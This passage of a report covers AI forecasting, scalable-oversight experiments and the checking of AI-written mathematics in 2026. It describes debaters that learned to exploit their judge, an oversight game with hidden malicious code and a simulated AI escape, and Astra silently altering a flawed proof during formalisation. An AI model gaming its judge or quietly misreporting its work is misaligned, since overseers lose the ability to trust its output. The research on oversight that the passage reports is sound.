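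Individual forecasters can have the same trouble over much shorter periods. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions its author made in January. By early March, her forecast for the 50% time horizon already looked too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She first thought this prediction had failed too, but after looking more closely she found the result ambiguous.

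### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and building superhuman AI during 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's writers estimate that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that rate, changes that the scenario fits into 12 months would take about 18.

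*AI 2027* predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, though OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than they predicted. Their estimate that progress overall ran at 65% of the predicted pace depends on how they weight such measures, and a simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%. Their timelines grew longer during 2025, but even 65% of the original pace would put the scenario's jump to superhuman AI between late 2027 and mid-2029. A government that had prepared for *AI 2027* would have been early, but perhaps only by a year or two.

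AI companies may also be too optimistic. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by that date about a 6% chance of being right.

Metaculus forecasts of general AI have also moved later. The question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* asks when a single system will pass a varied set of tests. In February 2025, the median forecast was October 2027. It moved earlier, to April 2027, by August 2025, returned to October 2027 two months later, and reached August 2028 by July 2026. Over those last nine months, the forecast moved ten months later, so the expected wait stayed at about two years. The forecast for the first fully general system, which must meet stricter criteria, hardly moved. It was July 2032 in February 2025 and September 2032 in a March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

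None of these dates has turned out to be wrong yet. Forecasters who moved a date later may have been right the first time, but the change means that rapid gains in mathematics did not persuade them that general AI was getting closer.

### Which misses people remember

People discuss the MATH and olympiad forecasts because the results were surprising. They rarely write about forecasts that came true, so anyone who judges forecasters by the famous examples will overestimate how often they fail.

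Questions that ask for a date create a similar bias. If forecasters predict that ten events will happen in 2040 and one happens in 2025, the only forecast anyone can check by then is 15 years too late, even if the other nine turn out to be right. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon's early study of 259 questions, shows this problem. In six of the seven date questions that had an answer, the event happened sooner than predicted. But when Dillon included unanswered questions, he found that forecasters had given five events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two had happened.

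Results on other kinds of questions suggested the same bias or none. Of 16 numerical results, eight implied faster or less safe progress than predicted and eight implied the opposite. For 41 yes-or-no questions about whether something would happen by a deadline, the median forecasts implied that about 17 of the events would happen, and 11 did. Dillon calls this weak evidence that forecasters expected too much, partly because one slowdown could affect many questions at once. Most of the yes-or-no questions also covered only a few months.

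The 2022 tournament is less open to this bias, because the organisers chose the questions in advance and reported all 38 that had answers by mid-2025. The participants underestimated AI on all four benchmarks but overestimated clean technology. For example, the median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. The tournament therefore doesn't suggest that people underestimate new technology in general.

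The best counterexample within mathematics is a survey that asked 421 participants to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Participants could extrapolate from recent results, which Steinhardt's forecasters lacked in 2021. Many were also early-career AI workers, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their success shows that the score could be predicted, but a government that listened to more sceptical experts might still have underestimated it.

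### From scores to dangers

The same participants were less accurate on questions more closely tied to harm. They predicted a top score of 62% on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity problems, but the best model scored 82%. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, and it did. But that rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and the company raised it partly as a precaution. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to beginners, so the participants may have underestimated OpenAI's caution more than the danger.

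Forecasters can also underestimate a danger by expecting too much of safety research. One of Steinhardt's four benchmarks measured how well image-recognition systems resist pictures altered to fool them, and it was the only one on which progress was slower than forecast in the first year. The miss was small, but anyone who relied on all four forecasts would have expected systems to be less capable and more robust than they were.

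In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if models reached certain results on tests of AI research. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes significant disagreement about what such results imply. Some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic.

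In the 2022 tournament, the participants who made the most accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about human extinction than the others. A good record of forecasting benchmark results is therefore not enough to decide whom to believe about larger questions such as extinction risk.

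## Experiments on checking work that exceeds the checker

Even a regulator that forecast AI progress perfectly would need someone who could judge the models' output. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer judge a stronger system's work. Researchers often test these methods on mathematics because experts can usually settle whether a proof is right and then count the weaker overseer's mistakes.

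### AI models as proof markers

Anyone who checks only final answers will accept many bad proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people read the proofs behind models' correct answers to contest problems. When an answer counted only if its proof was valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Their full collection has 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 problems. Thirteen people, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection, marked each proof right or wrong. Two of them marked about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4%. If each marker errs at a rate *p*, and the errors are independent, two markers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

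(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

This gives an error rate of about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one marker had overlooked a mistake.

GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the human markers on 89.3% of 292 test proofs. The human markers make occasional mistakes, so even a perfect marker would agree with them only about 95% of the time. This puts GPT-5's error rate at roughly 6%, close to the human rate. The true rate would be higher if GPT-5 tends to miss the same subtle mistakes as people. GPT-4.1 matched the human verdict on only 61.4% of the proofs, less than if it had marked every proof wrong, since 64% of them were wrong.

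Less encouragingly, GPT-5's agreement fell to 83.6% on undergraduate problems. Three of the four models that marked their own proofs were also less accurate on those than on other models' proofs, so a developer shouldn't rely on a model to catch its own mistakes.

The usefulness of such a marker depends on how many of the proofs it receives are correct. Suppose a marker misjudges 10% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones. If 900 of 1,000 proofs are correct, it accepts 810 correct proofs and 10 incorrect ones, so about 1% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If only 100 are correct, it accepts 90 correct proofs and 90 incorrect ones, so half of the accepted proofs are wrong.

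Models do worse when they have to say how good a proof is. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduces *IMO-GradingBench*, a set of 1,000 solutions to hard olympiad problems, most of them from the team's work on Google DeepMind's gold-medal model. A model must sort each solution into one of four categories (correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect) without seeing a reference solution. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Some of its errors were small, since calling an almost correct proof correct counts as a mistake.

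Luong and colleagues also built an automatic marker that receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average marks for each AI model over 30 problems correlated closely with those of human experts (0.96 on the easier set and 0.93 on the harder one), which makes it useful for ranking models. It is less reliable on a single proof, where marks that are too high or too low don't cancel out as they can in an average. It sometimes missed high-level errors of logic, and it marked down correct proofs that took an unusual route, which is a problem for oversight because a very capable system would probably take many unusual routes.

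In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues reported a test with planted errors. They inserted flaws, such as imprecise notation or a theorem applied without justification, into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad to make 48 solutions worth different marks out of seven. They measured agreement with a *weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. This measure counts a disagreement of three points nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

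Two human experts had an agreement score of 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best scored 0.53 without them. Three of the four models that Ospanov and colleagues describe in most detail gave marks that were too high, by about 1.4 to 2.2 points on average. Agreement improved when a model first generated an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly compared the arguments. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score, for example, rose from 0.45 to 0.63. But this method needs a marking scheme, which does not exist for a new theorem.

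Rough screening is already very cheap. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive models marked 435 proofs for a total of $2.74. Experts had passed only 21.6% of the proofs, so a marker that failed every proof would have agreed with them 78.4% of the time. On kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, that marker would score 0, while the three models scored between 0.609 and 0.730. These scores aren't comparable with those from the planted errors, because the models only had to match the experts on which proofs passed.

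AI models can also help human markers without replacing them. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their markers a summary of each proof, written by o4-mini, that pointed out possible flaws but gave no verdict. The markers reported that they worked faster and found errors more accurately. Their verdicts did not move measurably closer to o4-mini's, which suggests that they still judged the proofs independently.

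### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a second AI system should point out the flaws in the first one's work. In a typical debate:

1. A judge receives a question with two possible answers.
2. Two copies of a strong model each defend one answer, and neither sees the other's opening argument before writing its own.
3. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies, usually for a few rounds.
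4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer. If developers use the debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

The proposal depends on a lie being harder to defend than to expose. For instance, a judge can't easily confirm that 8,053 is prime, but an opponent who disputes it has to name a factor, which the judge can check with one division. If an equally capable opponent tries hard to win and still can't name one, the judge has some reason to believe the claim, but the debate won't reveal a flaw that neither debater can find.

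Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer without an opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews two experiments from 2024 that had different results. Khan and colleagues asked about passages that the debaters could read but the judge could not, and debate helped. Kenton and colleagues included mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the judge could see everything, and debate had little or no advantage over consultancy. Debaters can give the judge new information by quoting a hidden passage, but a judge who can already see the whole proof needs help with the reasoning, which seems harder to provide.

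Elasky and colleagues then tested when debate helps a judge who can see everything, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. In three of five model pairings, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

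Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic was involved. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check for both problems before relying on a debate. They also found that later rounds added nothing, so one good critique may work as well as a long debate.

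People may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known topics in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges picked the true claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy didn't help. Since the judges were choosing between two claims, their final accuracy was only a little better than guessing. Groups that used weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

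Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that might be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When the judges were copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. The pattern reversed on panels of different models, which is a reason not to use copies of one model.

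Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two strong models work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the result. The method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did about 3% to 4% worse for two stronger judges. These figures come from a single pair of strong models.

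The most worrying result in mathematics comes from a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, that trained debaters by rewarding them for convincing a weaker AI judge. The training raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### How the odds change with the gap in ability

Most of these experiments compare one judge with one stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the odds of successful oversight change as the gap widens. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess. If the Guard's rating in the game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

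chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The Guard wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, about 9% when it is 400 points behind, and about 91% when it is 400 points ahead.

A player's rating in the game also depends on its general ability. Below some level of ability, a model can't play at all, and small gains make no difference. Above that level, its rating rises linearly with ability. Eventually it may play perfectly, as any competent adult does at noughts and crosses, and then further ability doesn't help. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

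They fitted these lines to results from four games and found very different slopes. In one game, a model hid a malicious function in a program, and attackers gained far more from extra ability than the models inspecting the code did. Stronger attackers won mainly because their altered programs worked more often. The hidden functions in their working programs were no harder to spot. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Guards also gained more than Houdinis in Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer, and in a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from its developer.

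A weak Guard might still oversee a much stronger system through a chain, in which people check a slightly stronger model, use it to check a stronger one, and so on. Every link has to hold. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, that each point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating, and that the final system is 800 points more able than the first Guard. The formula then gives these odds:

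| Links in the chain | Guard's position at each link | Chance per link | Chance that all links hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points behind | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | Level | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 points ahead | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps make each link less likely to fail, but they require more links, any of which can fail. Four links work best here, and the chain still fails two times in three. If the game favours neither side at equal ability, extra links don't help. The chance of success is then about 1% with one link and slightly lower with two.

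Engels and colleagues used the slopes they had measured to estimate the chance of success against a system 400 points more able than the first Guard, with the best number of links. The chance was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden code and 9.4% for the escape. It was 51.7% for Debate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

These percentages apply only to the games and don't estimate the odds of controlling a real system. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a third model decided what happened in the escape story. The estimates also assume that the links in a chain are independent, although one compromised model early on could corrupt all the later ones. None of the games was about proofs. The numbers are less secure than the general finding that the outcome depended as much on how far the task favoured the overseer as on the gap in ability. Designers of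 oversight can choose tasks that favour the overseer.

### What Lean checks

Proof assistants help the overseer about as much as any tool can. In Lean, an author writes a statement in the formal language and then supplies a proof. A small program called the *kernel* verifies that every step follows, by one of a short list of rules, from the axioms or from definitions and theorems it has already checked. The result doesn't depend on how an AI model found the proof or whether anyone can follow it. But Lean lets authors add axioms and mark gaps with the word "sorry" to fill in later, so the overseer also has to make sure that no extra axioms or gaps remain.

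Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement says what its author meant. For example, the statement *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* is false in Lean if the author declares *a* and *b* as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), even though it looks obvious. Subtracting one natural number from another in Lean has to give a natural number, so the result is 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, Lean calculates 2 − 3 = 0 and then 0 + 3 = 3, not 2. The author can fix this by using integers, where 2 − 3 is −1, or by adding the condition that *b* is no larger than *a*.

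A mistranslation that makes a statement unprovable is harmless, because the author will notice that no proof works. A false claim that Lean accepts is more dangerous. With natural numbers, Lean accepts that 2 − 3 + 1 = 1, although the usual reading of the symbols gives 0. "Every number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime" also has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers. If a model writes its own formal statements and training rewards it for every proof that Lean accepts, the training may reward mistranslations like these.

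Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. That is far less work than reading the proof. For the Erdős problem about distances between points, the reader can skip nearly all of the 1.2 million lines. But a short statement can rest on definitions that few people know well, and *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people using formal tools must still understand how the tools behave and confirm that the inputs are well specified.

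### Benchmarks that people can no longer write

Marro and colleagues mainly consider what happens when people can no longer write problems that challenge the best models, or tell whether the answers are right. They propose that models write the problems and look for errors in one another's answers, while people settle only narrow disputes. A person who can't judge a 50-page proof may still see that line 212 divides by zero once someone points to it.

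One model writes a question and answers it. The other models try to show that the question makes no sense or that the author's answer is wrong, and if any of them succeeds, the organisers drop the question. Otherwise the other models answer it, and the author tries to find an error in each answer. A critic has to point to something specific, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow, or object that the answer is too vague to check. The two sides may debate the objection before a panel of other models votes on it, and if the panel isn't unanimous, a person decides. An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds.

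In a trial with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics, this produced 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The human adjudicators spent about 90 hours on the disputes. The ranking of the models correlated well (0.82 to 0.85) with their results on three ordinary contests. When Marro and colleagues replaced the people with GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model in the trial, the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that a judge can settle disputes about work it could not have produced. But people could settle these disputes too, so the trial can't show what happens when the objections themselves become too difficult for people to follow.

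An answer that survives may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question, since at least one answer must be wrong if the two contradict each other. GPT-5.4 judged about 4% of the pairs to be contradictory. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. The low rate among frontier models is a good sign, but models with similar training could also agree because they make the same mistake.

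### Work without a formal check

Critique transfers best to work where errors leave evidence a weaker judge can examine. A programmer can run a test that makes a program crash, and a court clerk can look up whether a case cited by an AI system exists. An economic strategy, however, may fail for reasons nobody can identify in advance. Marro and colleagues warn against extending their method to areas like this, and Elasky and colleagues call the benefit of debate outside checkable tasks a hypothesis.

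The experiment with human judges comes closest to ordinary oversight, because non-experts judged questions about science and technology. But every question had a known answer. When nobody knows the answer, researchers can't measure how often the judge is wrong, so an overseer may not notice that a method has stopped working.

For research that comes without a marking scheme, the agreement of 0.53 on planted errors is a better guide than the higher figures for models that had one. Even 0.53 may be too high if developers use the marker to reward a model during training. The proofs in these collections contain ordinary mistakes or flaws that people inserted, and no model wrote them to get past a particular marker. Wells and colleagues' debaters learned to exploit their judge once they were rewarded for winning, and a model rewarded by an automatic marker could do the same. Developers can watch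 for this by having people regularly mark a sample of the proofs that the automatic marker accepts.

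## Machine-written research mathematics and the people who check it

Mathematicians struggled to check very long proofs even before AI models wrote any. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than a grocer stacks oranges. The proof ran to hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculations. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years and could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which he and his collaborators finished doing in 2014 after about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of formal proof.

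In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had done the same job for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. Claude worked from a simplified version of a proof that mathematicians had accepted in the 1990s, so it was translating a known argument. Even so, AI has made proofs faster to check as well as to write, and Hales wrote in October that automatic translation into formal code "has become a practical reality in 2026".

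Whether people kept up with machine-written mathematics in 2026 depends on what they were trying to do. They can verify that a proof is correct without understanding it, and a backlog of unread proofs may be harmless.

### From First Proof to the unit distance problem

In February OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of the first round of First Proof. Some had been open for years before the mathematicians who set them found solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the results only as attempts, because correctness in such specialised fields "is hard to establish without expert review". In the October round, the time of the 30 expert markers was almost certainly worth far more than the $36 that Astra's answers cost.

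In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. The problem is to place *n* points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, so that for large *n* it stays below *n*^1.01, or *n* raised to any other fixed power above 1. The model's arrangements exceed one of these limits.

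Leading mathematicians verified the disproof and wrote a paper explaining it. The original proof was short enough for specialists to read as they would a colleague's. It also has a Lean version, so the disproof is probably the most thoroughly checked of the year's major claims. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, other researchers were already building on the result by August.

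### The summer's claims

In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. According to the conjecture, if a set of polynomial formulas turns one list of numbers into another, and a quantity calculated from the formulas, the Jacobian determinant, is a constant other than zero, then other polynomials can reverse them. A counterexample is much easier to check than a long proof, because a computer algebra program can calculate the determinant, and two different inputs that give the same output show that the formulas can't be reversed.

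On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra, on problems that had been open for at least a decade. One gave new limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. Quartz (2026) reports that the release included a 249-page manuscript and Lean versions of all ten proofs, with no steps missing. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean.

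The cost of finding the proofs was low, though accounts of it differ. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an OpenAI statement that seems to put it at about $2,000 for all ten, while Willison (2026) took the figure to be for each problem. Willison also noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would be much stronger evidence of the model's ability than ten from 1,000, though the number of failures doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct.

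### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an outcome mathematicians call *blowup*.

The institute's official statement gives four alternatives, and proving any one of them would resolve the problem. OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal model had proved alternative C. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes C as the claim that smooth solutions break down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force. The result doesn't settle whether they can break down without an outside force.

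In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and speeds up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the difficulty was making several terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a related approach. They combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up, but the force they needed was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem statement, calls the pair the heroes of the story.

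About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI started the first of them. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. Hales finished formalizing and checking his proof 16 years after he announced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can now run the Lean check without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the official one.

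Acceptance takes longer. International Business Times reported on 10 September that the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof (*OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*). OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. In November, *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) still cited the proof as a preprint.

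Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai had meanwhile begun to make the proof readable. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, spent about 180 pages on the first part of the construction and left the rest to a companion paper. They added a simpler model to explain what happens at the centre of the vortex, but "claim no original mathematical contribution". Their first paper came out the same month as OpenAI's announcement, so experts can work through such a proof in weeks if it matters enough to them, though few results will get that much attention.

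### When the formal proof is a different proof

In October a group led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof didn't match its written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) first shows how this can happen with a school-level example. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The researchers gave Astra a "proof" that wrongly factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the wrong factors give −1. Astra used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

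In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives, given bounds on another function's first *m* + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean version is weaker because it needs bounds on the first *m* + 5. The weaker version is enough for the main theorem, which Lean accepts. But a mathematician who uses the paper's lemma in later work would be relying on a statement that the Lean version doesn't prove.

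Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. The mismatch therefore casts little doubt on the theorem, but it means readers cannot treat the Lean check as a check of the paper.

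Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, translating mathematical prose faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result covers all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, and does not prevent anyone from comparing a particular paper with its code. When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra about the lemma, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes.

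Anyone can run OpenAI's Lean proof, but outsiders have had more trouble checking how the company came to its result, because only OpenAI can examine its own records. The company started work after hearing rumours about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI models to prove blowup for the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work the pair had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that anyone there saw the work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

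### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts from the same line of models. News reports gave totals of 722, 719 or 372 results because they counted different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts in the original release |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three on 7 October |
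| 372 | Families of related manuscripts |
| 300 | Main results with a Lean proof, about 42% of 719 |

A family can contain several proofs of one result, or a result and its consequences, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) refers to 722 papers on 372 open problems, but this count treats each family as one problem, which is only roughly right. Dividing 372 by 4,000 would not give the model's success rate because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

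An independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study advised OpenAI on how to publish the work but did not endorse the findings. Within a day, someone had found a sign error that invalidated one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 more, in some cases only to clarify the conditions of a theorem. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but most of the manuscripts had had few readers, so the share that needs correction is probably higher.

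Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean versions, but Infobae still put the share of proofs that have one at about 42% in late November. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

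OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and released the proofs of two. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn in every direction, to any number of dimensions. The other disproves a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third result is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. OpenAI gave that proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. The delay may spare other mathematicians from reading a faulty proof, but it also prevents them from checking it for errors.

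### How long the refereeing would take

Nobody has published a count of the hours needed to check the October manuscripts, so the table gives a rough estimate. It assumes that each of the 719 manuscripts has one main result and one referee. For each of the 300 results with a Lean proof, the referee spends four hours confirming that the formal statement matches the claim. The other 419 need ordinary refereeing, which varies enormously in length, so the table uses three assumptions about how long it takes. A work-year is 1,600 hours.

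| Hours per manuscript without a Lean proof | Total hours | Work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,390 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 17,960 | 11 |
| 200 | 85,000 | 53 |

The lowest figure might suit short papers by a careful human author. Forty hours seems more reasonable for badly written papers on difficult problems, and some will need far more than 200. But manuscripts in the same family may share arguments, which would reduce the total. On the middle assumption, 225 mathematicians could finish in a year if each gave 80 hours. There are that many mathematicians, but only a few of them may be competent to referee any particular manuscript, and they have other work.

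OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, or roughly 2,200 hours for 719 results. On the middle assumption, checking the results would take people about eight times as long as the model spent producing them. That comparison leaves out failed attempts and the time people spent preparing the release.

If every result had a Lean proof, the referees' work would fall to about 2,900 hours, or 1.8 work-years. This would show only that the theorems are true. Comparing each Lean proof with its paper would take longer. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

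Mathematicians could learn how reliable the release is with much less effort. Refereeing a random sample of 60 of the 419 manuscripts that lack Lean proofs would take 2,400 hours, at 40 hours each. If six were wrong, the error rate for all 419 would probably be between 5% and 20%.

Someone still has to check the manuscripts, and Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objects to burdening researchers with "a whole deluge of unverified proofs" without pay. The work would fall to people who did not choose to publish the manuscripts, while OpenAI gains the publicity.

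### Correct proofs that nobody understands

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history. He observed the next day that humans apparently still understood almost none of the proofs. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the proof is correct, then under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee even a slightly better approximation for many optimisation problems than the best known methods do.

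Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of that conjecture for as long as he had known her. The manuscript has a Lean proof, but she found the writing so bad that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked Astra, a different AI model from the one that wrote the manuscript, how accurate one step of the construction was, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. She still expects mathematicians to learn a great deal from such proofs.

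The manuscripts vary in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some as AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other researchers' work better than that. Poor exposition is the easiest of these problems to fix. Buckmaster called the first AI-written Euler proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two had planned to rewrite it, but news of OpenAI's interest made them publish early.

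Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sees a problem that would remain even if every machine-written proof were correct and well written. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surrounding territory. Mathematicians often learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution, so if a model solves a problem at once, they may miss ideas they would have found on the way. He called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to mathematics.

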